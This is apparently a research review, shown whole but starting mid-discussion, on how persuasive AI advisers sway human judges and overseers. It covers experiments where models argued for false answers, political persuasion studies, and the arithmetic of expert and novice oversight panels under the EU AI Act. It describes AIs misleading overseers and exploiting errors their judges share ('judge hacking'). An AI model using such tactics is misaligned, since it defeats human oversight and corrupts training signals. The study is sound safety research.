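These students had been unsure of their answers, which made them easy to persuade. In the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Starting confidence averaged 95%, and the chance baseline fell to about 3%. The adviser always argued for the false answer, so the harmful switch rate is the share of students it persuaded. The researchers randomly chose which students received feedback. For some students, they replaced the conversation with a one-sentence hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

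| Harmful switch rate | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. That difference could easily be chance, but the students showed no sign of having learned which adviser to trust.

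Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. Students whose feedback had confirmed the adviser's perfect record gave up a right answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had received no feedback. A rough calculation suggests that a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had some reason to defer, since feedback had shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right about all four. Most of them then dropped the answer they had been surest of. An overseer checking a usually accurate AI is in a similar position when the AI makes a rare mistake.

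Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of their comparisons fit this, but the 67% figure suggests that trust can also rise when advice is confirmed to be good.

Feedback also changed how students responded to hints, so they could have learned whether a source tended to be right without getting better at judging its arguments.

### Noticing a false argument without distrusting the adviser

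The students who received no feedback noticed some of the errors. The first four conversations of the second experiment concerned questions they felt sure about. When students disagreed with the adviser in these conversations, they adopted its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. They also said afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. Yet on the test question they followed both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

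Students who did receive feedback could tell that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 and the chance that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. An overseer who mistakes deception for incompetence might keep trusting the AI on subjects it seems to know well.

A larger study found that people did become warier. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers on a ten-question quiz while a chat partner argued for a randomly assigned answer to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. People followed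 Claude's false arguments less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but showed no clear decline in following its true ones. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, people followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A decline of 1.6 points per question adds up to only about 6 points over four conversations, and the groups of 35 to 50 students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment were too small to detect such a change. The quiz takers also had money at stake, unlike the students.

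The quiz takers were harder to mislead overall. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, and those who heard Claude's false arguments got 55.1% right. If the arguments never pushed anyone towards the right answer, they misled roughly one in five of the people who would otherwise have been right. The students' switch rates are therefore probably near the upper end of what a short conversation can produce.

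### Confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant given the same instructions to persuade. Judges' starting confidence on the test question averaged 90%. The adviser again argued against the judge's own answer, so judges who started wrong heard an argument for the true answer, and those who started right heard an argument for a false one. As in the first experiment, the results directly give the switch rate for each group.

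| Adviser | Average starting confidence | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (first experiment) | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5 (fourth experiment) | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant (fourth experiment) | 90% | 65% | 33% |

The unsure students in the top row mostly adopted whichever answer the AI defended, and they were no more open to true answers than to false ones. They had no position to defend, which is supposed to be an advantage of novice judges. Among the more confident judges, human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones. GPT-5 was also more persuasive for true answers, by 15 points, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect people much, since 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly identified it as an AI.

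People persuaded only 26% of judges when they had to defend a false answer that they had earlier rejected. They also got facts wrong in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for the language models.

To study confidence more closely, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a language model disagreed with the judge and the model's track record did not indicate whether it was right. Among judges who started with the right answer, the predicted chance of switching to the false one fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, the predicted chance of switching to the truth fell only slightly over the same range, from 83% to 77%.

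Confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones. This fits better with the idea that knowledge helps people weigh arguments, because a person who is right and sure may know something that counts against the false argument. If confident people were simply defending what they believed, confidence should have protected right and wrong answers about equally. But confidence was generally a poor sign of knowledge here, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

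There are two other possible explanations. A language model may argue better for the answer it would give without being assigned one, which is usually the true answer. Some false answers are also very hard to defend. One question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of conversations when it had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9. Excluding all conversations in which the AI gave up did not weaken the link between confidence and the truth advantage, but it left the overall advantage just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so overseers cannot expect newer models to abandon a bad argument under questioning.

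Hearing reasons did lead students to make many more good switches than bad ones, at least on questions where they already had a firm view. Before the test question in the third experiment, students without feedback accepted true answers 25% of the time and false ones 32% of the time when they saw only a hint. In conversation, those rates were 81% and 48%.

### Self-rated expertise and a taste for thinking

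After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from none to a college major or professional training. People who reported more study were no better at resisting persuasion overall (p = 0.40), in physics (p = 0.65) or in logic (p = 0.92). In probability, those who reported more study were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036), but one such result among several tests could be due to chance.

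This comparison uses self-ratings as a proxy for expertise, and they were a weak one. Only 3% of the ratings were at the top of the scale, and people who rated themselves higher were only slightly more accurate on the original questions, apparently by about two percentage points per step. Students in the feedback groups rated themselves after learning how they had done, which may have lowered some ratings. The test also did not separate resistance to false arguments from resistance to true ones.

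An older experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate headlines or trivia statements as true or false before and after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, with or without an explanation. When the AI deceptively explained why a false headline was true, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed the headline more than others did. The researchers suggest overconfidence as a possible reason and recommend testing what people actually know.

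People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuition, were no better protected from the deceptive explanations. But people believed false headlines less when the AI's reasons did not logically support its verdict. GPT-3 produced many explanations with this flaw, but current models probably make fewer obvious logical mistakes.

Need for cognition was the trait most clearly linked to resistance among the students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues. The questionnaire for this trait measures how much people like to think hard rather than how well they do it. The adviser's success rate was about 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Feedback had a much larger effect in the third experiment, where it cut the consistently wrong adviser's success rate by 27 points.

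### Rhetoric in a debate with an opponent

None of these advisers faced an opponent. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, misleading rhetoric still moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, even though an opponent argued the other side. The judges had not read the stories and could earn a small bonus for a correct verdict. The estimated effects of the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any one kind.

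Judges in these debates were right only about 51% of the time even when neither side used the added rhetoric, according to a calculation from the published figures. In the hidden-text debates, where verified quotations often settled the question, judges were right more than 80% of the time. Rhetoric may well matter less when a judge has evidence that strong, but this experiment cannot show how much less.

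Of the 297 judges who saw a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly identified which side had argued in a biased way. Those 88 judges sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have rejected a side for other reasons and then been more willing to call it biased.

Judges also reported bias almost as often when there was no added rhetoric (49%) as when there was (55%).

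Noticing the manipulative rhetoric did not make verdicts more accurate. Judges who identified the side using it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. A large difference was unlikely because the researchers gave the rhetoric to the truthful side as often as to the other, so judges who marked down manipulative speakers would reject some true answers along with the false ones. Spotting rhetoric would improve accuracy only if AIs used it more when they were wrong.

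Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each of the four stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first had the most correct verdicts, so those stories may have been easier.

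Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings after a debate were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have sided with the added rhetoric (p = 0.048). By contrast, in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, confidence before hearing the AI was protective. Confidence afterwards may only reflect how well the AI argued.

None of the experience judges reported helped them resist false arguments. Liu and colleagues asked whether they had judged or taken part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories and the kind of rhetoric used. Judges very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity (p = 0.048, one of several such tests). The questions about debating concern general skill at judging arguments, which may have helped the university debaters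 who judged stories they had not read. The researchers also recorded education and professional roles but report no analysis of either.

One story, about a stolen necklace, suggests what a better-informed judge might contribute. The decisive clue is a set of marks that pointed heels left in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Several of those 16 focused on an innocent guest's large pockets. Both groups had read about the same case, but they disagreed about which fact mattered. Experts often know which fact matters in their own field, but detective stories have no obvious experts to recruit.

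### What an expert group would add

The unsure students show that an open mind does little to protect a novice from false arguments. They started with the right answer about half the time, but when the AI then argued for the wrong answer, they switched to it 82% of the time. If they kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, they would catch about 9% of its errors (0.5 × 0.18).

An expert could do better than the students even if the expert were as easy to persuade as a confident lay person. Suppose the expert starts with the right answer on 90% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, and gives up those answers 60% of the time, the rate predicted for lay judges who were right and 90% confident. The expert would catch 36% of the errors, four times as many as the students. That figure would be higher if the expert's knowledge also helped them see through the argument. But the expert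 might start right on fewer than 90% of the questions that a capable AI gets wrong, which would lower it.

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues recruited specialists, so their results cannot show whether knowledge protects people beyond making them more confident and more often right. To test this, researchers could have physicists and students discuss the same physics questions with the same misleading adviser, then compare members of each group who started out right and equally confident. If the physicists kept their correct answers more often, knowledge would be giving them protection that confidence alone does not. The experiment would also need physicists who started out wrong, to see whether they accepted a true argument as readily as the students did.

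Finding suitable questions would be difficult. Physicists would answer the canoe question correctly almost every time, and might recognise any argument for the wrong answer as a familiar mistake. Most students would have to guess at a question hard enough to divide physicists, so few would be as sure of their answers as the physicists. Researchers would need questions that range in difficulty, and an AI that can make a false answer look plausible to someone who teaches the subject.

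## Large persuasion experiments: who changes their mind

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to show whether knowledge makes a moderate difference to how easily an AI persuades someone. Studies of political persuasion are far larger, sometimes with tens of thousands of participants. These were mostly members of the public recruited online, so the studies do not compare experts with novices. Some recorded how much participants knew about an issue, what they already thought of it or how much they trusted AI, but these measures are at best proxies for expertise.

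### Expert persuaders and ordinary listeners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

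| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

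This study compared persuaders. The debaters argued and members of the public listened, so the result does not show whether a champion debater would be harder for an AI to persuade than anyone else. The same limit applies to *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which a Llama model won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. The raters who decided those debates generally scored the model higher than the human debaters on clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and convincingness.

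AI's lead in the larger study seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. It replied with 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so participants had roughly 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read it and reply. A specialist might immediately recognise many of these claims as true or false, but a novice would have to look them up or leave them unchecked.

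Listeners mostly did not notice inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. That figure pools all listeners, so better-informed ones may have noticed more.

### Knowledge of the issue and prior opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners changed AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two did after correction for the number of tests. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people who started relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started relatively favourable, though people who already agree can't increase their support as much.

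The AI's lead over human persuaders may be smaller among better-informed listeners because the humans persuaded them more, rather than because they resisted the AI. Suppose an AI moves both less informed and better-informed listeners by 13 points, while a person moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 7.6. The AI's lead falls from 7 points to 5.4, even though knowledge gave no protection against it. These listeners were also better informed only by the standards of an online sample, which is some way short of expertise.

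An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed. The researchers recorded more about their participants than the later study did, and for some conversations they used details such as education, political knowledge and trust in AI to train the models or select their replies. Across all the methods they tried, this tailoring added only about 0.4 points.

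Tailoring could add nothing even if education and knowledge affect how easily people are persuaded. It helps only if different people respond to different messages. If novices were easier to persuade than experts whatever the AI said, knowing who was a novice would not help the AI choose its words. The main analyses compare models, prompts and training methods, and do not show whether educated or knowledgeable people changed their views less.

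Differences between topics give a rougher clue. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AIs argued for opposing candidates in three national elections. Voters who heard the case for Donald Trump and those who heard the case for Kamala Harris ended up only 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the two. The equivalent gap was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, it was 22.7 points among people without extreme views.

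Americans had presumably already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, while few had thought much about a ballot measure on psychedelics. A role for prior knowledge would fit other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. But voters were probably also more attached to their candidate than to a position on psychedelics, so knowledge may not explain the difference.

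People with strong opinions could still be persuaded. In the psychedelics experiment, the AI moved strong opponents of legalisation 14.8 points towards it and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it, compared with a control group. These groups were small (99 opponents and 209 supporters), and the experiment does not explain why the opponents moved so much further. The result suggests that people can hold a view firmly without being able to say much against a new argument.

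### Trust in AI and familiarity with it

Lin and colleagues also looked for the traits of people who moved furthest, using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits a sample to find groups that respond differently to the same treatment. The traits they tested included age, education, political interest, everyday use of AI and trust in AI. In Canada, trust in AI mattered most, and people who trusted it more moved further. In Poland it was age, with older people moving less.

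The researchers did this search after the fact and label it exploratory. The leading trait differed by country, which is a reason not to screen overseers by either trait.

In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, trust in AI made people more likely to follow a false verdict when the AI gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, trust made no further difference. Explanations may persuade sceptics too, because sceptics can respond to the content without trusting the source. However, participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have said they trusted the AI because they had found it convincing. The Canadian voters reported their trust beforehand, so their result is easier to interpret.

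There is evidence that distrust can also do harm by making people harder to correct. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models arguing against economic misconceptions were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI made people harder to persuade on politics. This could mean that people had become more discerning or merely more stubborn.

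### When movement can be scored as right or wrong

Conspiracy theories come closer to the questions an overseer faces, because many of them are false. Liu and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in theories ranging from faked moon landings to plots about vaccines. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into believing conspiracies. An AI that can correct people's false beliefs will therefore not necessarily leave them better informed. These studies, too, tested the public rather than specialists in the events or science concerned.

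The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, first released in 2025 under Philipp Schoenegger's name, used the same questions to measure how often AI arguments misled people and how often they corrected them. Claude's false arguments led people to get wrong roughly one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right. Its true arguments raised accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4%. If they never moved anyone from a right answer to a wrong one, they corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gives about 23% misled and 34% corrected.

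These quiz takers were more discerning than the unsure students who discussed physics puzzles with an adviser, since those students followed true and false arguments about equally often. Claude still didn't help the quiz takers overall. Their accuracy averaged 68.8% across true and false arguments, slightly below accuracy without Claude, because they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

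The quiz takers also varied a great deal in how often Claude misled them. Each heard about five false arguments from Claude. If everyone had been equally likely to follow them, individual rates would have had a standard deviation of about 23 points from luck alone. The actual figure was 32. Among people who took the quiz alone, scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, where luck would have produced about 14. After a rough adjustment for luck, people differed about twice as much in how often Claude misled them as in how many answers they knew.

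Some of that variation may have arisen during the quiz, since people who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer followed it less afterwards. The rest presumably reflects lasting differences between people, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to select good overseers. But the main analyses compare persuaders, so they don't show which kinds of quiz taker resisted.

Danry and colleagues did measure knowledge, but only by asking people to rate their own. When the AI gave honest verdicts without reasons, people who rated themselves knowledgeable believed true headlines more and false ones less. When it gave wrong verdicts without reasons, self-rated knowledge made no significant difference. People who rated themselves knowledgeable were more easily misled about false headlines only when the AI gave reasons for its wrong verdicts.

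The order of the questions, rather than overconfidence, may explain this result. Participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so someone who found a headline believable may have concluded that they knew the topic. Either way, the result counts against choosing overseers by asking them how much they know, but it is little evidence about people whose knowledge has been tested.

### Why the studies disagree

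*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Results varied widely around the average, and chance would not explain about 76% of that variation. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. No factor was significant alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, but the researchers warn that this may be overfitting, because they fitted five coefficients to only 12 results. They did not test whether the audience's knowledge mattered.

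Their search ended in May 2025, and some of the studies used GPT-3. A year later, AI clearly outperformed every group of human persuaders, which suggests that the average is out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

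This spread makes it risky to compare novices in one study with experts in another. Doctors who resisted one model in 2023 and lay people who were persuaded by another in 2026 might have responded identically to the same arguments.

### Why a changed opinion is a weak sign of failed oversight

Policy questions often have no right answer, so researchers cannot sort changes of mind into helpful and harmful ones. For example, someone who supports a tax more after hearing 37 claims about it has not necessarily made a mistake.

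The average shift on a 100-point scale is also a poor guide to how many verdicts change. Suppose an overseer approves an answer when their confidence in it passes 50. An argument that adds 10 points changes the verdict of anyone who started between 40 and 50, but an expert who started at 10 still rejects the answer. Experts who start further below 50 could therefore move as far as novices and make far fewer wrong decisions. Large shifts do move many people from opposition to support. In the study with elite debaters, 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

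The participants had no duty to check anything. They earned about £12 an hour whatever they concluded, whereas a code reviewer can run the program and may be held responsible for the result. People with a reason to check might catch more errors. But most adults already have some opinion about taxes or immigration, while an overseer facing an unfamiliar technical question may have nothing to weigh against the AI's argument. Political experiments could therefore overstate or understate how easily an AI would mislead that overseer.

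People's stated opinions are also an imperfect guide to their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it showed that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations, which work well on attitudes, are less effective at producing political action.

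Their own fourth experiment offered people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This was real behaviour, but a wrong decision could cost each person £1 at most.

AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is more reassuring for elections that are months away than for oversight, because an overseer's approval takes effect when they give it. By the time the overseer returns to their original opinion, a developer may already have used the verdict to train the model, or a hospital may have acted on it.

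A better test could use the same methods as these studies. Researchers could test the knowledge of specialists and lay people, give both groups the same questions with known answers, have an AI argue for an assigned side, and pay participants for correct verdicts. If false arguments persuaded 40% of the lay people and 30% of the specialists who started with the right answer, the experiment would need about 350 such people in each group, with one conversation each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small sample for political persuasion research, but 350 specialists in one subject are much harder to recruit than 350 members of the public.

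## Choosing, training and combining overseers

Organisations that train or use AI can hire domain experts as overseers, screen novices for skill at judging arguments, give a novice judge an expert to consult, or put novices and experts on the same panel. No study appears to have compared these arrangements on the same AI arguments, so organisations have to choose without that evidence. The case for each arrangement rests on experiments with only some of these groups, research into other kinds of judgement, and arithmetic.

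### The candidates

Domain experts are the natural choice when an answer depends on specialist facts, because they can often work out the answer themselves. In the medical experiments, the more experienced doctors accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But experts are scarce and expensive. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, could not rule out that aligning a very capable AI would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. They wanted judging in their own trial debates to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, ten million judgements would occupy about 1,400 people full-time for a year, and many specialities could not spare that many.

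Hiring may not keep up with the work either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the work each one takes. Hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. Suppose 100 reviewers can just cope today, the load grows by half each year, and the organisation hires 50 more reviewers a year. After four years it has 300 reviewers and enough work for 506. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends saving experts for decisions that need their judgement and using automated checks for the rest.

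Experts may also have a stake in the verdict. A radiologist might be judging a system that could replace radiologists, and in a small field the best-qualified people may work for the developer or a competitor. A novice contractor whose next job depends on the developer also has a reason to be agreeable. Professional habits matter too. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examined the skills, motivations and biases that court judges would bring to overseeing the AI systems that advise them, and concluded that the task is too big for those judges alone.

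The case for screened novices comes mainly from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research could find or train "superjudges" for AI debates. The project directly compared amateurs with professionals, but on their own predictions, not their responses to AI arguments. Nobody was trying to mislead the forecasters, and events eventually showed who had been right.

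Irving and Askell also suggested that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it. If so, a modest difference between candidates could decide whether oversight works at all, and screening would be worth a good deal of money. But they offered this only as an intuition, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that no single screening test would work for all of them.

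Letting a novice judge consult an expert takes less of the expert's time than having the expert judge. Two of Irving and Askell's informal trials suggest where the expert would help. In the first, specialists debated whether two classes of computing problem are probably the same, and a lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not notice or correct the misunderstanding. In the second, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, many of them about basic terms, and every judge who saw the debate picked the honest side. A neutral expert could have quickly cleared up the misunderstanding in the first debate, though two debates are weak evidence.

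The weakness of this arrangement is that the novice decides when to ask the expert. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a novice refers half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones to an expert who recognises 80% of errors. The expert reads only 140 answers but catches 40 errors, compared with 80 if the expert had read everything. The novice approves the other 50 wrong answers, so the expert never sees them. If the expert also reads a random tenth of the 860 approved answers, that sample will contain about five errors, and the expert will find four. This recovers few of the missed errors, but it shows that roughly one in 20 of the answers the novice approves is wrong.

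On some tasks, no human is an expert. A question may span more fields than one person knows, or require deeper knowledge than anyone has. Dividing it among specialists helps, but their errors accumulate. If an answer depends on four parts, and each specialist judges one part with 90% accuracy, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. For questions that people cannot judge, Irving and Askell advised recognising the limit and stopping the AI from pretending to answer. They expected inaction to be a safe fallback in most cases.

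That advice is hard to follow when judging whether a new AI is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake. Inaction would mean keeping the product off the market, and a developer may not accept "nobody can judge this" as a reason to do that.

### What a panel adds

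Panels can make up for weak individual judges if the judges' errors are independent. Take five judges who each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-choice question. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The panel therefore reaches 68%. Eleven such judges match one expert who is right 75% of the time, and about 25 match the 84% that three such experts would reach by majority vote. Replacing the single expert with novices saves money only if the expert costs more than eleven times as much per judgement as a novice.

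Majority voting makes a panel more accurate than its members when each judge is right more than half the time, but less accurate when each is right less than half the time. Suppose the AI exploits an error that five judges share, so that each is right only 40% of the time. If their votes are otherwise independent, the majority is right 32% of the time. With eleven judges, the figure falls to 25%. Irving and Askell mention this risk when they discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, the result behind the calculation.

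A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether other judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where everyone is prone to the same mistake. Each judge averages 60%, but a majority vote of eleven is right 73% of the time, compared with 75% if each judge were 60% accurate on every question. As more such judges join, the panel's accuracy levels off at about 80%, because a very large panel is almost certain to be right on the first four-fifths of the questions and wrong on the rest. Adding people who make different mistakes can raise accuracy above that level.

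*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several biases that could affect many judges in the same way. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two answers people prefer, their estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, and they often stop searching once they find something good enough. Recruiting more judges does little to correct biases that nearly everyone has.

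The next table compares three panels of five judges. It assumes that novices are right 60% of the time and experts 75%, that exploiting a shared error lowers a judge's accuracy to 40%, and that errors are otherwise independent.

| Panel | AI exploits no shared error | AI exploits an error novices share | AI exploits an error experts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| Five experts | 90% | 90% | 32% |
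| Three novices and two experts | 78% | 58% | 54% |

Five experts are the best panel unless the AI finds an error that they share. But developers who train an AI on a panel's approval reward it for finding such an error, and the training may continue until it does. The mixed panel never comes first in the table, but its worst result is much better than that of either other panel. It would still fall to 32% if the AI found an error that novices and experts both make.

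AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated raters would improve training. A related method weights judges by their known accuracy. For independent judges, the best weight is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the judge's accuracy, which gives 1.10 for the expert and 0.41 for the novice. Two experts who agree then outvote three novices, but three novices who agree narrowly outvote a lone expert. In the mixed panel, these weights raise accuracy from 78% to 81% when the AI exploits nobody and from 58% to 69% when it exploits the novices. They lower accuracy from 54% to 47% when it exploits the experts, so giving experts extra weight is risky if the AI may have found a weakness in their judgment.

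Drawing a fresh jury for each question makes it harder for an AI to exploit one person's quirks. Suppose a trick works on 4 people in a pool of 20. With one judge drawn at random, it succeeds 20% of the time. With a jury of five, it has to work on at least three members, which happens about 3% of the time. If the trick works on 12 of the 20, however, the jury raises its success rate from 60% to 70%. Juries therefore protect against judge hacking only when a minority of judges share the weakness. An organisation could look for common weaknesses by keeping some judges out of training and having them check a sample of what the jury approved.

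AISI also asks whether discussion before rating would help. In the science debates, voting raised accuracy but discussion did not, so there is little reason to expect that it would. Discussion can also destroy the independence that a panel relies on, so it makes sense to record each judge's verdict before the discussion.

This arithmetic applies only when there is a right answer to find. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues count "plural and contested values" among the bottlenecks in human supervision. If three panel members value privacy and two value convenience, the two are not mistaken, and outvoting them does not make the panel's decision more accurate.

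### What European law means by competence

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of this requirement (consolidated text in Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

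Article 14 applies to the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or stop the system.

Neither article explicitly includes domain knowledge in competence. The closest thing to an explanation is in Recital 91, part of the Act's introductory text, which describes competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). By that description, a recruiter who understands how a tool for sorting applicants fails might qualify without knowing the job they want. But what is "necessary" presumably depends on the task. Someone who knows no radiology could hardly interpret an AI's reading of a scan correctly, so the Act may require domain knowledge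 in such cases without saying so.

The Act's general duty to promote AI literacy does little to raise the standard. Under the amended text on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page, organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. According to *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a note by the law firm CMS, the Act requires no exams or certificates, but training must suit the person's background and the system. Article 26 imposes a separate duty, which a deployer cannot meet merely by offering a course.

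According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, exams and credit. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. If each person approves 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will approve only 4%. But if half of those mistakes involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, both will approve about 11%. Requiring two approvals also blocks more correct matches. If each person independently rejects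 10% of them, together they will block 19%.

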